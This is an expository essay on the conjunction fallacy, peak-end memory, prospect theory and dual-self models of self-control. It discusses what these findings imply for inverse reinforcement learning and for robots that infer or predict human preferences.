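The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer was the most persistent critic of this research. He noted that some statisticians apply probability only to repeated events. On their view, there is no correct probability that one particular woman is a bank teller, so nobody can get it wrong. He also argued that the errors disappear when people estimate frequencies, such as how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers.

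His third objection concerned language. In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) drew on the philosopher Paul Grice's point that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. They argued that the description of Linda would be irrelevant if "probability" had its mathematical meaning, so participants take the word to mean something like "plausibility", and the feminist bank teller is the more plausible character. They gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who was not a native speaker of German. Fifteen students broke the conjunction rule, and twelve of those gave no mathematical meaning. Only seven of the 39 explanations from all 18 students were mathematical.

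The study was small, and the students explained the word after ranking the statements. A student who understood the question but unknowingly answered an easier one might well explain the word the same way as a student who misunderstood the question from the start.

Kahneman and Tversky replied that the philosophical objection applied to only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 review. Many of the others concerned quantities with known values. They had already reported in 1983 that frequencies largely eliminate conjunction errors, and they thought this was because frequencies can make it obvious that one group includes the other. But frequencies do not prevent every error. In an experiment by Gluck and Bower, participants diagnosed 250 patients from their symptoms and learned the right answer each time. One disease was three times as common as the other. When participants estimated how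 often each symptom went with the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common.

Gigerenzer also complained that representativeness was so loosely defined that it could explain almost anything. Kahneman and Tversky answered that they did not need a definition, because they could measure it by asking a separate group of participants to rate similarity, as in the Tom W. study. This is a good defence of the experiment, but it helps less with predicting a new judgment, because someone has to collect the ratings first.

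Hertwig then suggested that "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does in "We invited friends and colleagues". In his test, students estimated that of 1,000 women like Linda, 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 were "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who saw the ambiguous phrase, 30% asked which meaning he intended.

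Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter through joint experiments, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports three experiments. Each participant estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one phrase. Hertwig predicted that the clumsy but clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" would remove the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that it would not. The experiments differed in whether participants also judged unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers.

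Two decades later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test without fillers on 1,032 people. The average estimates were:

| Study | Bank tellers | Bank tellers and feminists | Bank tellers and are feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, one filler | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Experiment 2, no fillers | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
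| Experiment 3, five fillers | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, no fillers | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Experiments 1 and 3 supported Kahneman's position and Experiment 2 supported Hertwig's, which surprised Kahneman. He suggested afterwards that people read a phrase more carefully when it stands alone. Hertwig thought that fillers distort estimates by prompting comparisons. The later study had no fillers and more than twice as many people per phrase as Experiment 2, and it still found the full effect with the clearer wording. Both explanations therefore seem unnecessary, and the result of Experiment 2 may have been chance.

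The results for James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family, gave Kahneman's side less support. In the 2021 study, people estimated that 18.4 of 100 men like James were Republicans and that 15.2 were "Republicans and artists", so there was no conjunction effect. One possible reason is that the gap between the two categories was smaller for James. People put artists only 18 points above Republicans for him, but feminists 49 points above bank tellers for Linda, so the likelier category had less room to pull up the estimate for James. Each person in these experiments judged only one phrase, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the error appears only when the groups are compared.

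The error's frequency depends heavily on how the question is asked. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite studies of such problems in which 87% of people made the error when ranking statements, 70% when rating them from 0 to 100 and 22% when estimating frequencies. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, offered people mild incentives and found fewer errors than Tversky and Kahneman had. They found far fewer when people could consult each other, especially in groups of three, and doubted that the fallacy matters much in real economic decisions. Across studies, however, payment generally reduces the error only a little.

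Marshall and Meins also tested whether slower thinking helps. They had 76 adults think aloud, which reduced errors about people like Linda, as a two-system account would predict. It did not reduce errors in a game with poker chips. In a typical round, a single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag in which two of the ten chips are blue. A team of two wins only if one member draws blue from an identical bag and the other draws blue from a bag with eight blue chips. The team's chance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is lower than the single player's 0.2, yet in an earlier study 29% of adults picked the team in rounds where the single player was unlikely to win. Some of these people may not know how to combine probabilities, in which case slowing down would not help them.

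### Averages in place of sums

Hertwig and Gigerenzer's argument about the meaning of "probability" cannot explain similar errors in prices and in reports of pain. Kahneman traces all these errors to how people represent categories. When people think of a group of similar things, a typical member with roughly the group's average features comes to mind, so averages are more accessible than sums. But many questions are about something more like a sum. Each extra bird saved adds to the value of a rescue, and each extra minute of pain makes a procedure worse. People who answer such a question by judging the typical member are using what Kahneman calls a prototype heuristic.

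This leads to two kinds of error. People neglect the size of a group, as they did with Tom W.'s fields. They may also value a group less after it gains something good but below average. The Linda error has the same form, since adding the bank tellers who are not feminists makes the group larger but less like Linda.

A well-known survey by Desvousges and colleagues illustrates the neglect of size. It asked people how much they would pay to keep migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average household offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Kahneman thinks people put a price on the feeling they got from picturing one bird. An economist who divided these amounts by the number of birds would conclude a bird is worth 4 cents in the first case and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. Defenders of such surveys have found some sensitivity to numbers,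 though Kahneman considers it far too small.

In an experiment with real sports card traders, the economist John List offered either ten cards in mint or near-mint condition, or the same ten plus three in poor condition. The traders valued the larger set less. If the good cards are worth 40 cents each and the poor ones 5 cents, adding the poor ones raises the total from $4.00 to $4.15 but lowers the average from 40 cents to about 32.

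In a follow-up with similar goods, List and two colleagues compared separate evaluation, in which each person sees one set, with joint evaluation, in which each person sees both. Relatively inexperienced people who saw only one set bid an average of $4.05 for the smaller set and $1.82 for the larger. People who saw both bid $2.89 for the smaller and $3.32 for the larger. Very experienced traders who saw only one set also bid less for the larger, but the difference was much smaller.

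Kahneman distinguishes choosing by liking from choosing by rule. People who see only one set choose by liking, bidding according to how attractive the cards seem. People who see both choose by rule, because they notice that one set contains the other and System 2 then applies the rule that more cards cannot be worth less. The implied value of the poor cards to these bidders is −$2.23 from the separate bids and +$0.43 from the joint ones.

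### Remembered pain

Experiences also have a size, which is how long they last. Redelmeier, a physician, and Kahneman asked patients undergoing a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, to rate their pain every 60 seconds. The procedures lasted between 4 and 66 minutes. Afterwards, patients rated the whole experience. These overall ratings had almost no correlation (0.03) with the length of the procedure, but they correlated 0.67 with the average of the pain at its worst and the pain just before the end. This pattern is now known as the peak-end rule, and a correlation of 0.67 means that it accounts for only about 45% of the variation in ratings.

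If the rule holds, adding mild pain to the end of a procedure can improve the memory of it. Redelmeier, Kahneman and a colleague tested this in a randomised trial. For half the patients, the doctor left the instrument in place, without moving it, for about a minute after the examination. This was uncomfortable, but the procedure never ended in severe pain. These patients remembered the procedure more favourably than the others.

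Kahneman and others tested whether memories of this kind affect choices. Participants held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. They held the other in 14°C water for 60 seconds and then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which is still unpleasant. When the experimenters asked which trial they would rather repeat, a substantial majority chose the longer one.

Suppose the pain is 8 units per second at 14°C and falls steadily to 5 over the last half minute of the long trial. Total pain is 60 × 8 = 480 for the short trial and 480 + 30 × 6.5 = 675 for the long one. The average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 for the long one. The long trial therefore involves 41% more total pain but leaves a milder memory.

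These participants had experienced both options but, unlike the joint bidders, still broke the rule. Interviews afterwards showed that they had noticed the trials differed in length, but not that the longer one contained the shorter. They therefore chose by liking, picking the trial they remembered as less unpleasant.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

In a 1997 paper, Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choice, and economists infer it from what people choose. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels while it is happening, which is closer to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by the word. The total experienced utility of an episode is the sum of its moments, or, if u(t) is the feeling at time t,

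U = ∫ u(t) dt, from the beginning of the episode to the end.

A rational agent who cares about how life feels and predicts it correctly will choose the option that feels best. People in the cold-water experiment did not, because they chose according to a memory that barely reflected how long the pain lasted.

An observer using standard inverse reinforcement learning would draw the strange conclusion from this experiment that people enjoy having a hand in cold water. Since rewards add up over time, the reward of the long trial is, ignoring discounting, the reward of the short trial plus that of the last 30 seconds. If most people choose the long trial, those 30 seconds must have a positive reward, and a program that acted on this inference would keep people's hands in cold water for longer.

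The observer could make the choices look rational again by including the worst pain so far in the state and giving a single reward at the end, equal to the negative of the average of the worst pain and the final pain. But this reward function describes how people will remember the trial, and a program that maximised it would add a final minute of milder pain to every painful procedure.

That is not always a mistake. A patient might knowingly accept another minute of discomfort for a better memory, especially if a bad memory would put them off the next examination. The people in the cold-water experiment were not making this trade, since they had not realised that one trial contained the other. An observer could not infer this from their choices alone, and the experimenters learned it only by interviewing them.

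Asking people afterwards how they felt does not solve the problem either, because the colonoscopy patients neglected duration in their overall ratings, just as people did in the choices. Ratings taken every minute come closer to experienced utility, but to add them up, the observer has to assume that the numbers measure pain on a consistent scale, so that two minutes at 3 are as bad as one minute at 6.

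Substitution can also distort what an observer infers about someone with ordinary values. Suppose a friend looking for Tom W. tries the library science building first, although Tom W. is more likely to be with the humanities students. An observer who assumes that the friend's beliefs are correct has to conclude that something else attracts the friend to that building, when the friend has only misjudged where Tom W. is likely to be.

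## A refused gamble: prospect theory as a model of the chooser

People also depart from the rational agent model when they know all the probabilities. Kahneman gives the example of a gamble with an even chance to win $150 or lose $100. Few people accept it, although they would gain $25 on average (0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 100). Most people refuse an even gamble unless the possible win is at least twice the possible loss.

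An observer who assumes that people maximise expected money cannot explain the refusal. Under the Boltzmann rule, the chance of refusing is 1/(1 + exp(25β)), which is never above a half. If eight people in ten refuse, the best-fitting β is zero, and the observer concludes that they choose at random. To avoid that conclusion, the observer has to assume something else about them. Perhaps they think the chance of winning is below 40%, which would make the gamble lose money on average, or they dislike gambling so much that they would pay more than $25 to avoid it.

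Another of Kahneman's problems is evidence against both ideas. People choose between a certain loss of $100 and a gamble with an even chance of winning $50 or losing $200. The gamble is again better by $25 on average, and in problems of this kind a large majority take it. Someone who would pay more than $25 to avoid gambling should accept the sure loss, and so should someone who puts the chance of winning below 40%.

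Economists have had a subtler explanation since 1738, when Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra dollar matters less to people the more they own. But this effect is tiny over such small sums. A person whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth W refuses the $150 gamble only if (W + 150)(W − 100) < W², that is, only if they own less than $300. The sure-loss problem leads to the same final wealth as the $150 gamble offered to someone $100 poorer. Under Bernoulli's theory, then, a person can refuse the $150 gamble and accept the gamble in the sure-loss problem only if being $100 poorer reverses their attitude to risk. Kahneman thinks nobody can take that idea seriously.

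### Gains, losses and decision weights

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, set out the version that most later models use, cumulative prospect theory. With their median estimates, a change of x dollars has the value

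v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for a loss.

Because the exponent is below 1, each further dollar matters less than the one before. This makes people cautious about likely gains and willing to gamble to escape likely losses. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, which means that a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

People also act as if they replaced each probability p with a decision weight,

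w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c),

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13 and a 95% chance gets 0.79, so people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

For the refused gamble, the formulas give:

value of winning $150: 150^0.88 = 82.2

value of losing $100: −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5

weight of an even chance: 0.421 for the win, 0.454 for the loss

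value of the gamble: 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5 = −24.2

Refusing has a value of 0, which is higher than the gamble's −24.2, so the person refuses. The gamble is about as unattractive to them as losing $15 for certain. Nearly all of this unattractiveness comes from loss aversion. If losses and gains counted equally, the gamble would be worth +8.5 and the person would accept. Using the true probabilities instead of the weights would only change its value to −23.6. In the sure-loss problem, the same formulas give −95 for the gamble and −129 for the certain loss, so the same person gambles.

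When a gamble has several possible gains, the theory weights them in order, starting from the best. The best gain, with probability p₁, gets the weight w(p₁). The next, with probability p₂, gets w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁), and so on. Losses work the same way, starting from the worst. Kahneman and Tversky's original theory of 1979 transformed each probability separately, which could make an inferior gamble look better. With the weights above, the 1979 theory would count a 10% chance of $100 as 0.19. If the gamble were split into a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $99, each part would count as 0.13, for a total of 0.26, even though the split gamble never pays more.

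The estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, whom Tversky and Kahneman paid a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. The students chose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts, which showed how much cash each gamble was worth to them. The median cash values for gambles over $100 were:

| Gamble | 5% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Win $100, otherwise nothing | $14 | $78 |
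| Lose $100, otherwise nothing | −$8 | −$84 |

A 5% chance of winning $100 is worth $5 on average, so someone who values it at $14 is seeking risk, like a buyer of lottery tickets. Someone who treats a 5% chance of losing $100 as equivalent to losing $8 is avoiding risk, like a buyer of insurance. When the chance is 95%, people instead avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four attitudes.

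The formulas describe individuals less well. When students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between the two values averaged only 0.55. The median parameters imply that an even gamble with a possible loss of $100 needs a possible win of $274 to be acceptable, but the median student asked for $202. Tversky and Kahneman put more weight on the general pattern than on the exact parameters.

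### Where the reference point comes from

In his 2003 papers, Kahneman explains the reference point by accessibility. The senses register changes more readily than levels. Water at 20°C feels warm to a hand that has been in much colder water and cool to one that has been in much warmer water. Kahneman argues that intuition evaluates outcomes in the same way, so a chooser thinks of the loss of $100, not the resulting level of wealth.

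The derivation explains why there is a reference point, but it does not yield the factor of 2.25, which has to be measured. It also does not determine where the reference point lies when the present state is not the obvious standard. A worker who expected a $1,000 bonus and received $600 could see the result as a gain of $600 or a loss of $400.

Accessibility also explains what Kahneman calls narrow framing: people usually consider a gamble by itself, because it comes to mind more easily than their other opportunities. The formulas give two separate offers of the $150 gamble a combined value of about −48 for someone who judges them one at a time. Someone who combines them sees a 25% chance of winning $300, a 50% chance of winning $50 and a 25% chance of losing $200. This combination has a value of about −17, so the person still refuses, but less firmly.

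Loss aversion became useful to economists when Richard Thaler applied it to choices without risk. People often ask twice as much to sell something as they would pay to buy it. In one experiment, half the participants, chosen at random, received mugs, and then everyone could trade. If owning a mug made no difference to its value, about half the mugs should have changed hands, but only about a quarter did. John List found that experienced sports card traders were much less reluctant to trade, even when trading mugs.

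An observer who knows all this still has to decide what to count as the person's reward. If it is money, loss aversion is a bias, and a helpful program would accept good gambles for them. If it is the value v, the program should refuse, because accepting would expose the person to painful losses. Kahneman sees merit in both positions. He compares an investor whose wealth has fallen from $4 million to $3 million with one whose wealth has risen from $1 million to $1.1 million. The richer investor has more reason to be satisfied, but the poorer one is probably happier today. Kahneman objects that "the long term is not where life is lived", though he accepts that taking the long view is part of what people mean by being reasonable.

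### The disease problem

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. People first frame the options, forming a representation that includes what counts as a gain or a loss, and then evaluate that representation. The formulas cover only the evaluation, and Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that nobody had a formal theory of framing.

In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known demonstration of framing, an unusual disease is expected to kill 600 people. Program A will save 200 people. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Kahneman reports that a substantial majority choose A. Other respondents, selected at random, read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one program 400 people will die, and under the other there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that 600 will. A substantial majority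 of this group choose the gamble, although the two programs are the same as A and B.

Applying the 1992 estimates to lives instead of dollars reproduces the reversal. The certain option has a value of 106 and the gamble 94 when the outcomes are lives saved, but −439 and −353 when they are deaths. The reversal comes from the curve of the value function and from the decision weights. Loss aversion plays no part, since it multiplies both options equally within each version.

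The rational-agent model requires invariance, meaning that two descriptions of the same outcomes must lead to the same choice. An observer who wants a reward function r over the number of survivors would need

r(200) > ⅓ r(600) + ⅔ r(0)

to explain the majority in the first group, and the opposite inequality to explain the majority in the second. No reward function satisfies both. With prospect theory, the observer can predict each group's choice from the wording, but still cannot say which program people want. Asking them in neutral words does not obviously help, because any wording draws attention to something. Kahneman concludes that "invariance cannot be achieved by a finite mind".

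Framing also matters outside the laboratory. Pennsylvania and New Jersey both offer drivers a choice between car insurance with a full right to sue and a cheaper policy that restricts it. The full right is the default in Pennsylvania, where 79% of drivers have it. The restricted policy is the default in New Jersey, where 30% choose the full right. An observer who inferred the value of the right to sue from these choices would reach very different estimates for two neighbouring states.

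The economist Thomas Schelling found a similar reversal among his students when he discussed tax. They were outraged at giving rich parents a larger child exemption than poor parents. He then pointed out that the tax table could take a family with two children as its starting point and add a surcharge for the childless. The students wanted the childless poor to pay a smaller surcharge than the childless rich, but this is the same as giving poor parents a smaller child exemption.

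### Robots that expect caution

A robot that works beside someone only has to predict what they will do, which is simpler than finding out what they want. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared two predictive models. One applied the Boltzmann rule to expected rewards. The other applied it to values from cumulative prospect theory, with the theory's parameters fitted to people's choices.

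The researchers first asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car when the traffic light ahead turned yellow. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red 95% of the time in some questions and 5% in others. People had either eight seconds to answer or no time limit, and they were given either no information about the odds, the exact probability, or the record of 380 earlier cars. Most people stopped in every condition, even though accelerating was better on average at 5%. Both models fitted the answers at 95%, but only the prospect-theory model fitted those at 5%. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it in 93% of trials, so they were not simply confused.

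The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time. Fifty people watched five videos of each tower, in which every stable tower stood and four of the five unstable ones fell. Most said they would build the stable one. The prospect-theory model again fitted much better.

These two results are weaker than they look. The unstable tower is worth 0.2 × 105 = 21 points on average, so the choice that Kwon and colleagues call suboptimal gives up only one point on average. Anyone who put the chance of success below 19% would be right to choose the stable tower, and five videos are too few to distinguish 19% from 20%. Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, which it values at 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one, because it overweights the 20% chance.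 The fitted model matched the answers only because its parameters could differ from those estimates. Kwon and colleagues also tested it on the same answers they had used to fit it, and a model with six adjustable parameters can match a single percentage whether or not the theory behind it is true.

Ten people from Stanford then built towers with the real robot and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. When the robot used the Boltzmann model, it predicted the unstable tower and often reached for the cup that its partner wanted. With the prospect-theory model, people finished sooner and the robot's arm travelled a shorter distance, and both differences were statistically significant. These results show that better predictions help. However, a robot that counted which tower people had built before would have made the same prediction, and Kwon and colleagues did not test one.

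The researchers' best evidence for prospect theory is in an appendix. Seventeen people each played two maze games with a two-minute limit, knowing there was a 5% chance that the maze had a second set of rewards. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game and tested them on the other, and the prospect-theory model did better. In the test game, 12 of the 17 gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. At another point, 15 chose a safe 0.9 points over a path that was worth more on average but carried a 5% risk of losing 10. Overweighting small probabilities can explain both choices.

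### Inferring attitudes to risk

Kwon and colleagues told the robot the rewards. In risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, the observer tries to infer a person's attitude to risk from their behaviour, and sometimes their rewards as well. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, did this with a theory of risk from finance. Their model person considers a set P of possible probability distributions and judges each action by its expected cost under the worst of them:

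perceived cost of Z = max over p in P of the expected value of Z under p.

The person is neutral towards risk if P contains only the true distribution, and always prepares for the worst case if P contains every distribution. The observer starts with every distribution and removes those that are inconsistent with the person's actions.

This model also covers uncertainty about the probabilities. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the known urn when red wins $10, and they still prefer it when black wins. No single belief about the unknown urn makes both preferences reasonable, but both are reasonable if people prepare for the worst mixture for each bet.

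Majumdar and colleagues tested the model on ten people in a driving game. Each player had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without overtaking it. Every two seconds the car made one of five manoeuvres, including a sudden slowdown with a probability of 2.5%. Some players dropped back just before each manoeuvre, while others stayed close throughout. After training on one minute of each player's data, the model predicted following distance in the next minute more accurately than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten players, by up to about 30%. For one player its error was 11.6, against 5.6 for the risk-neutral model, because it had ruled out almost none of the possible distributions. Averaged over all ten players, the two models' errors were 5.9 and 6.0.

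In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) extended the method to people who plan several manoeuvres in a row. They tested ten people in a more realistic simulator and found a clearer advantage, especially where a collision was possible.

However, the finance model cannot reproduce people's choices in Kahneman's pair of gambles. One of its axioms states that adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the perceived total by the same amount. The sure-loss problem is the $150 gamble with $100 subtracted from every outcome, so under this axiom anyone who refuses the gamble must also accept the sure loss. The model therefore describes drivers who keep a safe distance better than it describes people trying to avoid a loss.

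Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, used a value function from prospect theory. Their agent learns by comparing what happens at each step with what it expected, which serves as the reference point. It passes the difference through the value function, so disappointments can count for more than pleasant surprises. They tried the method on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers built from a company's prices and travel times. Singh and colleagues objected that the observer must choose the form of the value function and the measure of risk in advance.

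Recent work applies prospect theory to learning from stated preferences. One example is KTO, a method of training language models. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. Simulated users compared pairs of robot actions, each with 50 possible outcomes. Some users judged the actions by expected utility and others by cumulative prospect theory. One learning program assumed expected utility, and another estimated the prospect-theory parameters along with the rewards.

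For users who followed prospect theory, the prospect-theory program chose better actions, and its advantage persisted as the data grew. The expected-utility program seems to have accounted for these users' fear of rare collisions by distorting its estimate of what they valued. For users who followed expected utility, the expected-utility program did better, because the other program's extra parameters only made learning harder. Tung and colleagues didn't test real people, so their results don't establish which theory better describes real users.

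Other researchers use prospect theory to simulate people who deal with AI systems. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) models the human player in a repeated game as someone who learns each strategy's payoffs from experience and then picks the strategy with the highest prospect-theory value.

### How well the theory holds

The choice patterns behind prospect theory have replicated far better than the priming studies. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 problems from 1979 to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currency amounts. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 results replicated. Within single countries, 81% of the effects were significant in the original direction, but 77% were smaller than in 1979. Replication also varied widely by problem, and the least reliable one replicated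 in only 15% of countries.

The study supports the general patterns, such as a preference for certainty and the reversal between gains and losses. It did not test the 1992 formulas, and its results are more informative about groups than about any one person. Ruggeri and colleagues cite another large replication that tested individuals for nine of the theory's patterns and found nobody who showed all nine. An observer who assumes that a particular person has the median parameters will therefore often be wrong.

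Loss aversion has been more controversial. In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), the marketing researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that losses do not in general affect people more than gains do. They argued that inertia explains findings such as people's reluctance to trade mugs, since keeping a mug means doing nothing. Refusing the $150 gamble also means doing nothing, so inertia could explain that too. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues replied in *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020) with five samples totalling 17,720 people. Those with more knowledge and experience of a subject were less loss-averse, but still loss-averse.

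Inertia cannot easily explain one result of the 1992 experiment. Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 students to compare two 50-50 gambles, so neither choice meant doing nothing. One gamble offered a loss of $20 or a win of $50. The other had a loss of $50, and the students said how large its win must be to make the two equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so the typical student wanted $62 more in winnings to make up for $30 more in losses. When the researchers raised the stated amounts by $70, so that all the losses became gains, the typical student wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference. This is limited evidence because the sample is small, but the result is what loss aversion predicts.

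In *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices in nearly 10,000 gambling problems and used neural networks to search for the value and weighting functions that best predicted them. Prospect theory did better than expected utility, but models in which people's evaluation of a gamble depends on the alternative did better still. If people do evaluate gambles this way, parameters estimated from one set of gambles may not predict choices in another, as the 1992 estimates fail to do for the cup towers.

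Binz and colleagues modelled choice without a formula in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025). They trained an existing language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and ten million choices. The trained model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well in some tasks that differed from those in its training. Xie and Zhu responded in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025) that the model may rely more on patterns in a participant's earlier choices than on the task itself.

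Even a perfect version of Centaur would answer only part of the observer's question. It could predict that someone has an 80% chance of refusing the $150 gamble, which is enough for a robot to stay out of that person's way. A program that manages the person's savings also needs an estimate of whether they would be glad, on reflection, to have taken the gamble.

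## A dieter on a grid: inverse reinforcement learning with two systems

A program that acts on someone's behalf has to distinguish the wishes that drive their choices from the wishes they would endorse. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, tried to do this by modelling a person with two reward functions, one for each system. He worked out how such a person would plan, simulated dieters who plan that way, and compared what different observers would infer from their movements. The model draws on economic research that predates Kahneman's two-system account.

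### Planners, doers and menus

Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, started from the observation that people joined Christmas clubs, savings schemes that for many years paid no interest, apparently because the clubs helped them not to spend the money. This is a puzzle for standard theory, in which a consumer can never gain by having fewer options.

Their model divides a person into a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a series of doers. Each doer controls spending in one period and cares only about that period, so the first doer, if unrestrained, would borrow against all future income and spend it at once. The planner can restrain the doers by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by making them feel guilty about spending, though guilt also spoils some of their pleasure. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) listed the 1981 published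 version of this model among the contributions for which Thaler received the Nobel prize.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, described a similar conflict without dividing the person. In their example, someone prefers a vegetarian lunch when asked in the morning but will crave a hamburger by lunchtime. This person would rather go to a restaurant with no hamburgers, even if they could resist one. From axioms about how people choose between menus, Gul and Pesendorfer derived a formula for the value of a menu A:

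U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y).

Here u(x) is the value of option x when it is the only one available, and v(x) measures how tempting x is. The person picks the option with the largest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the chosen one.

Suppose kale has u = 1 and v = 0, and a doughnut has u = −1 and v = 1.5. A menu with only kale is worth 1, and a menu with only the doughnut is worth −1. From a menu with both, the dieter picks kale, but the menu is worth only 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 because refusing the doughnut takes effort. If the doughnut's v rises to 5, the dieter picks it, and the menu with both is worth −1, the same as the menu with only the doughnut.

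Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, returned to two kinds of self, a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who have the same tastes but care only about the present period. They showed that the conflict between them is equivalent to a single optimisation problem with a penalty for self-control. Decisions about later periods carry no such penalty, because the present short-run self doesn't care about those periods.

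In one application, people decide at a bank how much cash to take to a nightclub. They save as much as they would with no self-control problem, because they can limit their spending in advance. But if they receive a small unexpected sum at the nightclub, they spend all of it, so they judge small gambles against the cash in their pockets. Bernoulli's explanation of the refused $150 gamble could then work, because the $300 limit it requires is implausible for total wealth but reasonable for pocket cash.

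### One snack, now or later

Peysakhovich's dieter chooses between a doughnut and a kale smoothie, with these rewards:

| | Doughnut | Kale |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, r₁ | 1 | 0 |
| System 2, r₂ | −1 | 1 |

System 1 suggests the option with the higher r₁, and System 2 can override the suggestion at a cost. The control cost is a weight ψ times the System 1 reward that the dieter gives up. The dieter picks the action a with the largest

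V(a) = r₂(a) − ψ(max r₁ − r₁(a)).

This is −1 for the doughnut, which has no control cost, and 1 − ψ for kale. The dieter therefore chooses kale if 1 − ψ ≥ −1, or ψ ≤ 2. This is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula with u = r₂ and v = ψr₁.

Now suppose the dieter chooses a snack to eat n periods later. The two systems discount the future by different factors, γ₁ and γ₂, with γ₁ smaller. The doughnut is worth −γ₂ⁿ and kale is worth γ₂ⁿ − ψγ₁ⁿ, so the dieter chooses kale if

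ψ ≤ 2(γ₂/γ₁)ⁿ.

With γ₁ = 0.6 and γ₂ = 0.99, the limit is 2 for a snack eaten at once, 3.3 for one eaten a period later and 5.4 for one eaten two periods later. A dieter with ψ = 5 therefore chooses the doughnut when the snack is at most one period away, but orders kale two periods ahead. If they can change the order on the day, they will switch to the doughnut, so a dieter who knows this has a reason to make the order binding.

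In Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 model, the short-run selves ignore the future completely, which corresponds to γ₁ = 0. The limit would then jump from 2 to infinity after a single period, however short. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) criticises this feature and lets the short-run selves look ahead. It cites a study by Myerson and Green, who asked people how much money now would be as good as $1,000 later. The answers implied a yearly interest rate of 132% over the first week, 82% over the rest of the first month, about 42% over the rest of the first year and less than 10% beyond three years.

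This gradual decline fits a System 1 that cares somewhat about the near future. The money in that study was hypothetical, but Fudenberg and Levine also cite studies with real payments that found a gradual decline, though one found a smaller decline. The evidence supports the general shape of Peysakhovich's formula. It does not show that people have two systems, because hyperbolic discounting also produces a gradual decline.

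### Differences from Kahneman's account

Peysakhovich cites Kahneman's 2011 book for the two-system model. He keeps its idea that an automatic suggestion comes first and overriding it takes effort. This makes the dieter's lapses systematic, unlike the random mistakes produced by the Boltzmann rule.
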